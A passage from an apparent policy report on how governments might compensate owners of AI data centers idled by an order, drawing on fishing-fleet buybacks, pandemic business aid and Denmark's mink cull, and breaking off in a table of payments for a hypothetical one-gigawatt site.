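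Ireland's scrapping scheme followed in 2022. Afloat's *BIM Issues Details of State's Whitefish Scrappage Scheme* (2022) sets out the rates, and a minister's answer in the Oireachtas (2023) adds the deductions. Together they give roughly this formula:

Payment = tonnage × (€3,600 + catch share × €8,400) × (1 − age reduction) − earlier tie-up support

Gross tonnage (GT) measures a boat's enclosed volume, not its weight. The catch share ranged from 20% to 100% in five steps, depending on how a boat's landings compared with the highest in its class. The age reduction could reach 15%.

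Suppose a 22-metre trawler of 150 GT landed half as much as the best boat in its class. That puts it in the 60% band, so the rate is €3,600 + €5,040 = €8,640 per GT, or €1,296,000 for the boat. A 10% reduction for age lowers this to €1,166,400. If the boat also spent two months tied up for €59,000 a month, the state deducts the two-thirds of that money the owner kept, about €79,000. The owner receives about €1.09 million and has to pay the crew and the scrapyard out of it.

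The scheme based payments on landings from 2018 and 2019 or from 2020 and 2021, so nobody could increase their payment by catching more fish after hearing about it. The same safeguard would work equally well for records of chip use.

The government offered a total of almost €75 million to the owners of 57 boats. By September 2023 it was going ahead with 39 of them, totalling 6,300 GT, at a cost of €60 million, according to the Oireachtas (2023). That tonnage was about 80% of the 8,000 GT the government had wanted to remove. These 39 boats cost about €1.5 million each, while the other 18 offers averaged about €0.8 million. Some applicants complained in Fishing News that their offers were well below the market price. The higher average for the 39 boats suggests that the catch premium persuaded some owners of large or productive boats to leave, though it does not show how many would have left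 anyway.

### A smaller fleet that can catch more

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, estimated the fleet's catching ability rather than measuring it directly. It used the European Commission's figure that technology lets boats catch about 3% more each year, or 60% over sixteen years. It applied this increase to the 71% of the fleet that remained, which gave about 1.14 times the original catching ability (1.60 × 0.71). The 3% is rough, but an improvement of only 2.2% a year would have cancelled the whole reduction.

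This calculation does not isolate the effect of the buyouts. Boats also left because of high fuel prices, poor catches and mergers, and the fleet might have been even larger without the payments. But the auditors looked at individual schemes in seven countries in 2010 and found that some had achieved much less than the authorities reported.

One French programme covered 36 boats totalling 4,407 GT, scrapping 18 and improving the other 18. France reported a cut of 1,480 GT, or 33%. But ten of the scrapped boats, totalling 1,213 GT, had already been approved under earlier schemes, so the new programme removed only 267 GT, or 6%. Officials shutting down AI chips could make the same mistake if they counted machines that the owner had already agreed to retire.

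Denmark reduced its fleet by 27% between 2003 and 2009, mostly without paying anyone to scrap a boat. It let owners buy and sell fishing quotas, so those who wanted to expand could buy out those who wanted to leave. The auditors caution that this suited Denmark's fisheries and might not suit waters where boats catch many species together.

A government could copy the Danish method by issuing fewer computing permits than owners currently need and letting owners trade them. Owners who kept running would then compensate those who stopped by buying their permits. This would be of little use if an order idled nearly all capacity, because few buyers would be left.

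### Owners offer their worst machines

When a government offers a fixed price per tonne, the owners who accept are often those whose boats earn least. A chapter in *Fisheries Buybacks* describes how this can become self-fulfilling, because an agency that expects only unproductive boats offers a low price that only the owners of such boats accept. The chapter suggests letting owners bid or making several rounds of offers.

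Most of the countries in the 2010 audit based payments on tonnage alone. The owner of a typical 100 GT boat received about €450,000 to €550,000, however much fish the boat had caught. In France, a boat could qualify for a scheme aimed at Celtic Sea cod even if cod made up only 0.1% of its catch.

The auditors checked ten scrapping projects each in France, Spain and England, and found that five of the thirty boats were already inactive. Spain paid €1.61 million for a boat that had burned in South America nine months before its owner applied. The boat still met the rule requiring 120 days of fishing in the previous year, because it had fished that long before the fire.

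Owners of AI chips would have the same incentive to offer their least productive machines if the government idled only part of the country's compute and let them choose which machines to idle. The equivalent of tonnage would be the number of chips or the megawatts they draw, both easy to measure. Suppose the government pays $3,000 for each idle chip, and a new chip does ten times as much computing as an old one. Removing one new chip's worth of computing would cost $3,000 if owners offer new chips and $30,000 if they offer old ones.

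The government should therefore pay by measured computing capacity. Inspectors could run a standard test on each machine and check its logs to see how much it was used in the months just before the announcement. The government could reasonably pay something for a working machine without customers, since its owner could put it to use tomorrow, but the rate should be low. Ireland's formula was fairly generous on this point, as a boat that had landed almost nothing could still get €5,280 per GT before deductions, 44% of the maximum.

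### The machines that remain get better

A buyout makes fishing more profitable for the boats that stay, at least at first. *Buybacks in Fisheries* notes that fewer boats share the income and each may catch more, but that a buyout alone may not sustain these gains. Higher profits also give the remaining owners money for better engines and equipment.

The EU fund that paid for scrapping also subsidised improvements to other boats, as long as these did not increase the boats' ability to catch fish. Officials checked that tonnage and engine power had not risen, but rarely checked whether the boats could catch more fish. In Britain, the fund subsidised a new propulsion system that made one boat faster, and its skipper told the auditors that catches had gone up.

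EU law limited the size of each country's fleet, but the limits were too high to matter. At the end of 2009 the fleets could have grown by almost 200,000 gross tons (GT) without exceeding them.

Computing capacity would probably recover from a partial cut much faster than a fishing fleet does. A fleet whose fishing power grows 3% a year needs almost twelve years to make up for a 29% reduction. If owners of AI computing capacity replaced their running machines quickly enough to raise their computing power by 30% a year, they would make up for the same reduction in about sixteen months. After a 90% cut, like the one at the lower end of Buterin's range, they would need almost nine years. Upgrades would therefore offset a small cut sooner than a large one.

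To prevent this, the government would need to cap the total computing power in operation at the level left after the order, not at an earlier peak. Owners of running sites could still replace a broken chip, but if the replacement were twice as powerful, they would have to switch off another chip as powerful as the old one. A cap on the number of chips would not be enough. The limits on chip research and production in MIRI's draft treaty would also slow the upgrades, but owners could still install chips that had already been made.

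### Owners spend the payment on newer machines

The clearest case of reinvestment is a programme Denmark ran in 2009 and 2010 to help its fleet cope with high fuel prices. Of the 40 boats in it, owners scrapped 34 with public aid and modernised the other six. The rules required owners to put a sum at least equal to their aid into modernising, building or importing boats. The money helped to pay for six new boats and four imported ones, although the EU fund behind the programme did not allow direct subsidies for building boats.

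The Danish authorities reported a 43% cut in capacity, from 11,555 GT to 6,639 GT. But the starting figure included 5,813 GT of unused rights to add boats. The existing boats totalled 5,742 GT, so the fleet's actual tonnage rose by about 16%.

Agence Europe's *European Commission validates Irish scheme to support fisheries after Brexit* (2023) describes a later €2.8 million scheme to buy similar paper rights from owners who held capacity on account but had not attached it to any boat. For compute, the equivalents would be chips on order and grid connections for buildings that do not exist yet. A government might want to buy or cancel these, but it should count them separately from machines that were running.

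An obvious safeguard would be to forbid owners to spend the payment on new chips. Ireland did something similar by requiring boat owners to state in advance how they would use the money. Before receiving the last instalment, they had to sign the *Final Compensation Sum Statutory Declaration* (2022), a form from the state fisheries agency, Bord Iascaigh Mhara, swearing that they had disposed of the boat and would spend the money as stated.

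A ban on spending the compensation on new chips would be hard to enforce against a large AI company. The company could pay its rent and interest with the government's money, then buy chips with the cash it would otherwise have spent on those bills. A better rule would forbid the whole corporate group from increasing the computing power it owns or rents while the payments continue. The rule has to cover renting because an idled company could otherwise spend its compensation on time in somebody else's data center.

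A government can set such conditions when it pays voluntarily. If a court awards compensation for a taking, the owner can generally spend the money as it likes, so the limit on new capacity would have to come from a separate law that applied whether or not the owner accepted payment.

### Machines and rights move elsewhere

Scrapping a boat does not necessarily remove its right to fish. Under EU rules, a scrapped boat lost its licence, but the national quota stayed the same. Governments could give the boat's share to others. The European Court of Auditors found that France and Poland cancelled the rights attached to scrapped boats, while Denmark and Spain let owners transfer some of them, so an owner could collect the scrapping payment and also sell those rights. A data center owner might similarly collect compensation and then sell its spare electricity supply to a rival that was still expanding.

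Official records were also unreliable. Britain had paid to scrap 65 boats by the time of the audit, but the fleet register still listed three of them as active. The register wrongly showed no public aid for the other 62, and France had made the same mistake for 87 of its 155 scrapped boats.

Poor records would do more harm under an idling order, because the machines still work. An owner could sell them to a country the order does not cover, or move them to a subsidiary there, and the payment would then have helped to relocate the computing instead of stopping it. *Transnational Buybacks* describes how fisheries that cross borders suffer from jurisdictional problems and weak or absent property rights. Computing is easier to relocate than fishing, because a chip can do the same work almost anywhere with enough electricity, while a catch has to come from a particular sea.

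The government would therefore have to ban unapproved transfers while the order lasted. It could record every chip's serial number, inspect the sites at irregular intervals, and pay monthly so that it could stop paying at once if chips disappeared. The power to reclaim earlier payments would deter an owner who planned to sell everything in the final month. If an owner needed to sell chips to pay its creditors, the government could approve a buyer who promised to keep them idle, and make the remaining payments to that buyer.

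### Owners build for the next buyout

In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) discuss the criticism that new capacity tends to seep back into a fishery after a buyout. In a later paper, *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark, Munro and colleagues examine how expecting a buyout can give owners a reason to build more boats beforehand. They conclude that tradable quotas like Denmark's cannot be relied on to remove this problem completely.

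Irish owners had good reason to expect another buyout, since the 2022 scheme was the country's third for whitefish boats. A cut-off date would give chip owners less incentive to act on a similar expectation, but the government would have to keep to it in any later scheme, or owners would learn to ignore it.

### The Pacific groundfish loan

In 2003 the United States bought out part of the trawl fleet that catches groundfish, species that live near the seabed, off California, Oregon and Washington. The government had declared the fishery an economic disaster three years earlier. NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program* reports that the government paid $45.7 million through a reverse auction to remove 91 boats and 239 permits. That averages about $500,000 per boat. The permits included some for crab and shrimp, so the sellers could not simply move these boats into those fisheries.

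Taxpayers initially provided only $10 million. The rest was a federal loan to the remaining fishers, who were expected to benefit from having fewer competitors. They were to repay it over 30 years through a fee of 3.5% to 5% of the value of the fish they landed. Fish buyers collected the fee and passed it on to the government.

Interest on the loan began to accrue in March 2004, but the government did not set up a way to repay it until September 2005, according to Saving Seafood (2020). The delay added $3.8 million in interest. If that accrued on the whole loan of nearly $36 million, the rate was about 7% a year. At that rate, interest alone on the trawl fleet's $28.4 million share would cost about $2 million a year. The fleet would have to land $40 million worth of fish a year for a 5% fee to cover it.

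The smaller crab and shrimp groups had all repaid their shares by 2017. The trawl fleet had by then paid $29.8 million, more than it had borrowed, but still owed $24.2 million (Parker 2017, *BuyBack Program for Non-Whiting Trawl Fleet Continues to Generate Excessive Costs*). The government proposed refinancing the loan in 2015, but in 2017 the fleet still faced an extra charge of $10 million to refinance.

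In August 2020 the government cut the principal by $5.9 million with money from Congress. The Monterey Bay Fisheries Trust's *West Coast fishermen score a big win with federal buyback loan relief* quotes one San Francisco trawler owner as saying that the savings could be "the difference between fishing and staying tied up". By March 2023 the balance had fallen to $9.8 million, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program Sub-loan Balances* (2023). The fee has been 2.25% since January 2025. Including the later relief, taxpayers have covered about $16 million, or 35% of the original purchase.

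A similar loan in Alaska's pollock fishery worked better but was also expensive. The remaining fishers borrowed $75 million to help buy out nine large factory ships. NOAA Fisheries' *American Fisheries Act Pollock Buyback Program* shows that by February 2020 they had repaid the full loan plus $72.3 million in interest.

The groundfish loan shows that the companies that keep running can pay for much of a buyout if the government starts collecting early. Timing would matter even more with compute, because an idled data center may reopen in two years, while a scrapped boat never returns and its former competitors benefit for years. A levy on the companies that stayed open should begin in the first month, while scarcity is raising the prices they charge. A thirty-year fee would mostly fall on companies that had gained little from the pause or had not existed at the time.

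### World trade rules

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which came into force in September 2025, bans subsidies for catching overfished species but allows them if they help to rebuild the stock to a sustainable level. Its text appears in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023). The main articles don't mention payments for scrapping boats or tying them up. Paying an owner to scrap a boat would probably be allowed, because it ends fishing instead of supporting it. A scheme like Denmark's, which required owners to reinvest the money, would be harder to defend if the new boats caught overfished species.

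The agreement does not yet contain general rules on subsidies that make fleets too large. Negotiators dropped these rules in 2022 to reach a deal, and full negotiations should resume in 2027, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026). If negotiators have not agreed on the rules by 15 September 2029, the existing agreement is due to lapse. It does not bind the 42 members that have not ratified it, including Indonesia, the world's second-largest fishing nation.

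The reporting rules may be a more useful model for compute than the ban. Governments must report what kind of fishing they subsidise and, as far as possible, the capacity of the fleet and the name and identification number of every boat that benefits. A WTO committee reviewed the first reports in October 2026 (WTO, *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee*, 2026). Countries that agreed to idle their data centers could similarly report each payment with the serial numbers and measured capacity of the machines. Other governments could then check whether those machines had stayed off and whether the owner had installed new ones elsewhere.

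## Paying fast and correcting later: pandemic business support

Germany closed its restaurants, bars and gyms on 2 November 2020. It opened applications for aid on 25 November and made the first payments two days later, according to *Abrufzahlen und Antragsverfahren der einzelnen Programme* (2020). These were advances of up to €10,000, a limit the government raised to €50,000 on 11 December. Officials settled the full claims afterwards, and in the summer of 2026 thousands of firms in Bavaria alone were still waiting to learn how much they could keep.

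The owner of an idled data center would need money just as quickly to cover its fixed costs. During the pandemic, governments paid fast by using formulas that needed only a few numbers, usually a firm's earlier revenue, its fixed costs or its wage bill.

### A share of earlier revenue

For November and December 2020, Germany paid closed firms according to what they had sold a year before:

Payment = 75% × revenue in the same month of 2019 × share of the month's days spent closed

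*Höhe und Leistungszeitraum der Novemberhilfe*, the Bavarian version of the rules, gives the formula for November. Under it, a restaurant that took €60,000 in November 2019 and had to close for 29 of the 30 days in November 2020 receives €43,500.

A government annex, *Anlage Außerordentliche Wirtschaftshilfe* (2020), described the payment as a lump sum for costs, although firms did not have to report any. The payment equals lost profit only if a firm's avoidable costs are 25% of its revenue. A hotel that saves 15% of its revenue by closing loses 85% and gets back 75%. A bar that saves 40% loses only 60%, so it does better closed than open. Germany limited the excess by deducting other state aid for the same month, but it let firms earn up to a quarter of their earlier revenue before reducing the payment.

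Firms too new to have revenue from November 2019 could use October 2020 instead, but older firms could not, even if they had doubled in size since 2019. A similar rule would be a problem for many AI companies.

The formula was also meant for fairly small sums. *Anlage Novemberhilfe*, another government annex, estimated that the November aid would cost about €15 billion and stated that some firms had probably reached the €1 million limit that the EU then set for simple pandemic aid. Germany added an extended version for larger claims, which required firms to compare their operating results with those of the same months in 2019, keep their losses as low as they reasonably could, and subtract any costs they had avoided. A large data center's claim would exceed €1 million almost at once, so its owner would have had to prove the actual loss.

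### Fixed costs

Germany's bridging aid, which ran from June 2020 to June 2022, reimbursed part of a firm's fixed costs, such as rent, interest and insurance. In most phases the firm had to have lost at least 30% of its revenue. *Term Sheet Überbrückungshilfe IV* describes the last phase, which was open to firms with up to €750 million in annual revenue and to larger ones if an order had closed them. According to a Bundestag paper, the government capped the monthly grant at €500,000 for firms affected by the closures of December 2020 and 2021, and at €200,000 for another category of firms.

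In the phase that began in November 2020, the state at first paid 40% of fixed costs if revenue had fallen by 30 to 50%, 60% if it had fallen by 50 to 70%, and 90% if it had fallen further. The jumps between these bands could reward a firm for selling less. Suppose a hotel used to take €100,000 a month and has fixed costs of €40,000 a month. If it now takes €31,000, its revenue has fallen by 69% and it receives €24,000. If it takes €29,000, its revenue has fallen by 71% and it receives €36,000. By turning away €2,000 of business, the hotel gains €12,000 in aid. A data center that is completely shut down would always be in the top band, but one allowed to run at a third of its capacity could have the same incentive to turn away business.

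EU state aid rules contained a stricter test, for "uncovered" fixed costs:

Uncovered fixed costs = fixed costs − (revenue − variable costs)

A government could pay up to 70% of uncovered fixed costs, or 90% for small firms. If the hotel still takes in €29,000 and spends €9,000 of it on food and laundry, it has €20,000 left to put towards its €40,000 of fixed costs. The other €20,000 is uncovered, so a small hotel could receive €18,000, half of the €36,000 the German formula gave. Germany could pay the €36,000 only under the separate EU rule for simple aid.

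An entirely idle site has no revenue or variable costs, so all its standing costs are uncovered. Under the EU test, a large owner would have to bear 30% of them, plus everything above a cap per corporate group, which the Commission raised in steps from €3 million to €12 million. The test counted normal depreciation as a cost but excluded one-off write-downs, so an owner who decided halfway through an idling order that its chips had become worthless could not have claimed that loss.

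### Wages

Other governments tied their aid to jobs. Britain's furlough scheme at first paid 80% of the wages of employees who had no work, up to £2,500 a month. The American Paycheck Protection Program lent money to firms with fewer than 500 employees and then forgave the loans of those that kept their staff. The usual loan was two and a half times the firm's average monthly payroll, up to $10 million. A firm with a monthly payroll of $40,000 could borrow $100,000, and if it kept its employees and spent at least $60,000 on wages, it owed nothing. It could use the rest for rent, interest and utilities.

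A wage formula would do little for the owner of an idle data center, because data centers employ few people for the money invested in them. But economists have studied the American programme closely, and their results show how much money a government can waste when it pays nearly everyone.

Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*, traced the money to three groups: workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs; landlords, suppliers and lenders who would otherwise have gone unpaid; and business owners who would have kept their staff and paid their bills anyway. They estimated how many jobs the loans saved by using payroll records to compare firms just under the limit of 500 employees with firms just over it.

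About 93% of small businesses received a loan, most of them within two months. Autor and colleagues estimate that the programme saved 2 to 3 million job-years over 14 months, at a cost to the government of $170,000 to $257,000 each. Only 23 to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. (The two ranges are consistent if an average job paid about $58,000 a year.) They say the aid was not targeted because the government lacked the administrative systems to do it, and note that other rich countries directed more of their aid to firms in financial distress.

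These percentages are based on the jobs the programme saved, and by that standard money that reached a landlord or a bank missed its target. An advance to the owner of an idle data center would be meant to reach landlords and banks, so the main concern is the third group. A cloud company with large cash reserves would pay its rent with or without help, while a smaller firm that had borrowed to buy its chips might default within months. The government could save money by excluding the rich company if it paid only to prevent bankruptcies, but if it paid because the order had imposed a loss, the company's wealth would not justify excluding it.

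### Fraud and broken conditions

Quick payments also attracted false claims. In 2023 the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration, which ran the Paycheck Protection Program, estimated that about $64 billion, 8% of the total, had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers. The agency disputed the method and put likely fraud across all its pandemic programmes at $36 billion. In Austria, the finance ministry checked thousands of cases and found that recipients had wrongly drawn almost €160 million, according to Kronen Zeitung's *160 Mio. Euro! Minister fordert Corona-Geld zurück* (2026). The Austrian figure covers errors that officials found, while the US inspector general extrapolated from warning signs such as duplicate bank accounts, so the two figures are a poor basis for comparing fraud in the two countries.

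A genuine firm could also take the money and break the conditions. Switzerland banned recipients of hardship aid from paying dividends. SECO's *COVID-19* (2026), a letter from the Swiss economics secretariat, reports that federal auditors found 32 new cases of firms that paid them anyway. A dividend ban would suit compensation for compute owners well, since auditors can see dividends in a company's accounts. However, an American or Chinese parent could take cash out of a local subsidiary through loans or management fees instead, so the ban would have to cover those too.

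### Germany's final accounts

German firms estimated their losses when they applied for bridging aid. Their tax advisers later had to file a final account with the real figures, and the state paid any shortfall or reclaimed any excess. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), the German parliament's research service, most of these accounts were due by March 2024, and some firms had until September.

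Bavaria received 445,000 applications and paid out €11.9 billion, an average of about €27,000 per application. Officials had settled 340,179 of 361,454 final accounts, or 94%, by 1 July 2026, according to IHK München's *Schlussabrechnung Corona-Wirtschaftshilfen* (2026). The share had been 81.5% nine months earlier, according to IHK München's *Schlussabrechnung Corona-Wirtschaftshilfen* (2025). More than 21,000 accounts were still open four years after the last month of aid.

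Many of the disputes are about small sums. Medienservice Sachsen reports 7,100 objections to repayment demands in Saxony worth €55 million, an average of about €7,700 each. Another 85 cases, worth a total of €570,000, had reached the courts. By then, Saxony had begun to drop some demands against recipients in difficulty.

North Rhine-Westphalia's higher administrative court let the state reclaim an entire grant because the recipient had never filed a final account, and held that he had no right to a personal reminder (Bischoff Steuerberatung's *Neustarthilfe* (2026)). But the same court ruled that officials may not simply reduce a grant to zero because some documents are missing (Bischoff Steuerberatung's *Corona-Hilfen* (2026)).

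Whether firms that had put themselves in the wrong category had to repay their aid depended on what each side could prove. A court in Schwerin made an online travel agency repay its December aid because it had given false information about how the closures affected it, according to Bischoff Steuerberatung's *Dezemberhilfe* (2026). A court in Gelsenkirchen let a self-employed man without a lawyer keep his. It held that an authority withdrawing a grant must prove the grant was unlawful, and that the line of business he had entered on the form was not sufficient proof (Bischoff Steuerberatung's *Dezemberhilfe* (2026)).

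Baden-Württemberg has had to reverse its clawback of emergency aid entirely for some firms. It paid the aid under rules issued on 22 March 2020 and later demanded much of it back. In October 2025 the state's higher administrative court ruled that the early grant decisions had not made the purpose of the money clear enough to justify this. The governing parties then proposed a law to compensate firms that had already repaid, which a committee of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2026) considered in February. Thousands of hairdressers, shopkeepers and other small businesses can apply for refunds from December 2026, according to LKZ's *Corona-Soforthilfe* (2026). The state therefore bears the administrative costs of paying the money out, collecting it and paying it out again.

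Courts in North Rhine-Westphalia have also found that some of the aid broke EU state aid law and that the authorities must recover it, as IB.SH (2026), the development bank of Schleswig-Holstein, told applicants in January. Firms that met every German condition could lose money because the scheme itself went beyond what the Commission had approved.

### The Danish mink farmers

Denmark's treatment of its mink farmers resembles an idling order more closely than restaurant aid did. The state shut an entire industry because it considered the industry dangerous, and let each owner choose between closing for good and waiting to reopen.

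In 2020 Denmark had about 1,100 fur farms with some 15.5 million mink. The first farm tested positive for the coronavirus in June, and by 2 November 191 farms were infected, according to the European Commission's *State Aid SA.61945 (2021/N)* (2021). Scientists had found mutated versions of the virus in the animals and feared that one could make vaccines less effective. On 4 November Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that farmers had to kill every mink in the country. The government promised a "tempo bonus" to farmers who finished by 19 November.

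Frederiksen's government had no legal power to order the cull on farms far from any infection. A commission of inquiry later criticised the prime minister's office for grossly misleading farmers and the public, and found that officials had received a clearly unlawful instruction (Nordsøposten). Parliament passed a law authorising the cull on 29 December, when it was too late to save the animals. The same law banned mink farming until January 2022, and parliament later extended the ban by a year. Owners of AI chips could switch them back on if a court found an idling order unlawful, but the farmers had lost breeding stock that had taken decades to develop.

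Farmers who wanted to reopen could claim their fixed costs for as long as the ban lasted. These included heating, accounting, necessary maintenance and the wages of someone to look after the buildings. They received no compensation for lost profit or general wages, because they and their staff could take other work or claim benefits.

If a farm had made losses on average in recent years, the state deducted the average loss from its payment. This rule would work well for compute. Suppose a site has standing costs of 60 a year and would have lost 10 by operating. A payment of 60 would leave the owner better off than without the order. After deducting 10, the state pays 50, and the owner loses 10, the same as if the site had operated.

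Farmers who closed for good received much more. The state took over their buildings and machinery and paid what these were still worth, plus the farm's expected income for 2022 to 2030:

Income for one year = price per skin × skins produced − operating costs

The state discounted future income to its present value. It based skin prices on the average for 2010 to 2019, excluding the best and worst years, which was 332.75 Danish kroner (DKK), or about €45. It raised this price by up to 5% for farmers with better skins. A commission could not set a farm's costs more than 25% below the average. A separate scheme for the dead animals covered 2021.

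The choice of years mattered because prices had peaked in 2011 to 2013 and hit a ten-year low in 2019. Denmark argued that using 2019 alone would have been unfair to farmers because fur prices move in cycles. But a farm that spends DKK 250 on each skin would earn about DKK 83 per skin at the average price and only DKK 16 at a price 20% lower. In 2024, after press reports that farmers might receive DKK 10 billion too much, a member of parliament asked the Danish agriculture ministry, the Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2024), for a study by the consultancy EY. AI chip rental prices have a much shorter history than fur prices, and an average over several years would include chips that nobody uses any more.

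About 1,230 mink farms, nearly the whole industry, applied for permanent closure, along with 300 related businesses such as feed producers and skinning plants. In the first 201 cases the state paid an average of DKK 986 per skin, almost three times what a skin sold for. A farmer who stayed dormant would have had fixed costs covered for a year or two and then had to buy new animals for an uncertain market. A government that hoped to restart its data centers after a pause would have to avoid making permanent closure so much more attractive than a temporary one.

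### Eight years to value the farms

Independent valuation commissions inspected each farm and its accounts. If the accounts were not detailed enough, the commissions used figures from similar farms. Under an order published by Retsinformation, the government's legal database, farmers could instead ask to have the whole business valued on expropriation principles. Either side could appeal to a higher commission.

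The ministry wanted to finish all cases by the end of 2024. Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri's *Status for erstatnings- og taksationskommissionernes behandling af sager om erstatning og kompensation* (2022) shows that the ministry had already begun to doubt this in September 2022, after the first 25 test cases. By the end of 2022, the commissions had completed no cases for farms that had mink in 2020. In 2023 the government introduced a faster track, which used a simpler calculation to make each farmer an offer within two to four months of receiving the documents. Farmers who disliked the offer could go back to the commissions.

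By the end of 2025 the state had decided 425 of about 950 cases for farms that had mink in 2020, according to *Revisionen af statsregnskabet for 2025* (2026), a report by Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national auditors. The farmer or the state had appealed in 88 of the decided cases, and the outcomes could change what all the other farmers receive.

Advances kept some farmers going in the meantime, but they were slow too. By late October 2021, almost a year after the cull, mink farmers had received DKK 2.1 billion, or 17% of what Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2021) then expected to pay them.

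In 2021 politicians expected a total bill of DKK 15.6 to 18.8 billion. The estimate reached DKK 29.5 billion in early 2024 and has since hardly moved. The Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2025) broke it down as follows:

| Cost | DKK billion |
|---|---|
| Closure compensation for mink farmers | 13.3 |
| Closure compensation for related businesses | 4.0 |
| Other compensation, including speed bonuses | 4.3 |
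| Demolition of farms | 4.3 |
| Administration and other official tasks | 3.1 |
| Total | 29.0 |

The commissions and their secretariat account for DKK 1.6 billion of the administrative costs, or more than DKK 1 million (about €140,000) per applicant. Closure compensation rose from an estimated DKK 12.9 billion to 17.3 billion, although neither the method nor the group of recipients had changed. The Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2025) reported that the European Commission was willing to treat the increase as a technical change, partly because the original approval had called the budget an estimate.

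But the Commission's approval expires on 1 April 2027, and Denmark cannot extend it. Before then, farmers need a decision that they are entitled to compensation, even if officials calculate the amount later. Trafikstyrelsen's *Statsstøttefristen for tildeling af nedlukningserstatning til minkvirksomheder og følgeerhverv* (2026), a note from the agency now in charge, set 30 September 2026 as the latest deadline for documents and warned that farmers who could not prove their entitlement would get nothing. The agency moved two teams onto these decisions, which delayed the final calculations. It now expects to finish in the third quarter of 2028, nearly eight years after the cull, according to B.T.'s *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026). The latest estimate of the total, from early 2026, is DKK 29.1 billion.

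### A payment sequence for idled compute

No government has a procedure like this for AI data centers, but the pandemic schemes suggest how one could work. In the first week of an idling order, each owner would list its sites' standing costs and support the list with loan agreements, leases and its last audited accounts. The state would pay most of that amount, perhaps 80%, every month. Suppose an owner reports €10 million a month and receives €8 million. If auditors later accept €9.5 million, the state owes another €1.5 million for each month. If they accept only €7 million, the owner owes €1 million for each month, which the state can deduct from later payments while the order lasts.

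The state could pay the advance as an interest-free loan and forgive whatever the owner turned out to be entitled to, as the American programme did. The owner would then have to prove its costs, and officials would not have to show years later that a grant had been unlawful. But the loan could break debt limits the owner has agreed with its banks. The state could solve this by agreeing that the banks be repaid first, but it would then lose its money if the owner went bankrupt. A guarantee from the parent company would protect the state better, since many data centers belong to subsidiaries with few other assets.

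Auditors would settle the accounts once a year. They should first decide whether the owner is entitled to anything and then pay whatever nobody disputes, so that an argument over lost profit does not delay money for rent. The first payment notice would have to explain when the owner must repay, for example if it overstated its costs, found another paying use for the site or secretly restarted the machines. Baden-Württemberg had to refund the money it clawed back because it had not made the repayment conditions clear at the start. A deadline for clawback claims, perhaps three years after the order ends, would let owners close their books.

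Some of the difficulties of pandemic business support would be much smaller in a shutdown of AI computing capacity. The owners of large data centers are few and well known, so officials would not have to check hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar applicants or guess which were really in business. These companies already have auditors and finance departments that can produce documents in days. But each mistake would involve far more money, and the owners could afford to dispute it.

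Audited accounts would not be enough on their own, because they usually cover a whole corporate group rather than a single site. A company that trains its own models may set any internal price for the use of its chips, and it can move shared costs, such as software engineers' pay or head-office rent, onto the idle site. Officials would need separate accounts for each site from before the order, or at least a fixed rule for dividing the group's costs.

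Having few owners does not guarantee quick decisions either. Denmark had only about 1,500 applicants but still took years, because it valued each business individually and forecast nine years of income. An advance based on standing costs avoids that forecast, but any later payment for lost profit would require it. In the EU, a government should therefore ask the Commission for an approval that lasts beyond the final appeal.

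## What each rule would pay for one idle data center

If a government kept a one-gigawatt AI data center idle for 18 months, the rules governments have used in other industries would give its owner between $3.75 billion and $16.5 billion. No government is known to have made such a payment, so these sums are calculated for a hypothetical site. They depend on what the machines cost, how long they last and what their computing time would have sold for. Published estimates differ most on the price of computing time.

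### The example site

The site uses one gigawatt of electricity for its servers and about 1.3 GW in total, including cooling and other equipment. Its sole owner paid $28 billion for chips and other computing hardware, which it writes off evenly over five years, and $12 billion for buildings and power equipment, which it writes off over twenty. The owner rents out the chips for $12 billion a year. Its avoidable costs are $1 billion a year and its standing costs are $2.5 billion.

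These are illustrative round numbers, though several are close to published estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware through satellite images and permits, gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, or 68%. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) uses a newer figure of $50 billion.

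The hardware's lifespan is less certain. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) assumes that owners replace their chips every four years. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site counts 24% of the hardware's price as a cost each year, which is about right for a five-year life with 6% interest. That site costs $8.5 billion a year, including about $0.6 billion for electricity. The example site costs $9.7 billion a year, of which $6.2 billion is depreciation. If the hardware lasts only three years, the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model rises to $13 billion, so a site with $12 billion in revenue would lose money.

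Estimates of the yearly revenue from a gigawatt of computing capacity differ by a factor of eight. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips rents for about $12 billion a year at $3 per chip-hour, and that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, using much higher list prices, estimate that a new 100-megawatt site takes in nearly $200 million a month, equivalent to $24 billion a year for a gigawatt. The site's revenue could fall to tens of millions a month before the owner replaces the chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a customer who needs a very large block of compute within months may pay up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, and that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt by selling access to its own models.

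The example therefore describes a company that rents out chips at an ordinary price. A company that owns its chips and sells its own models would lose far more revenue if the same building were shut down.

### Four payments for the same 18 months

| Rule | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Standing costs, as in pandemic aid for fixed costs | 1.5 × $2.5 billion | $3.75 billion |
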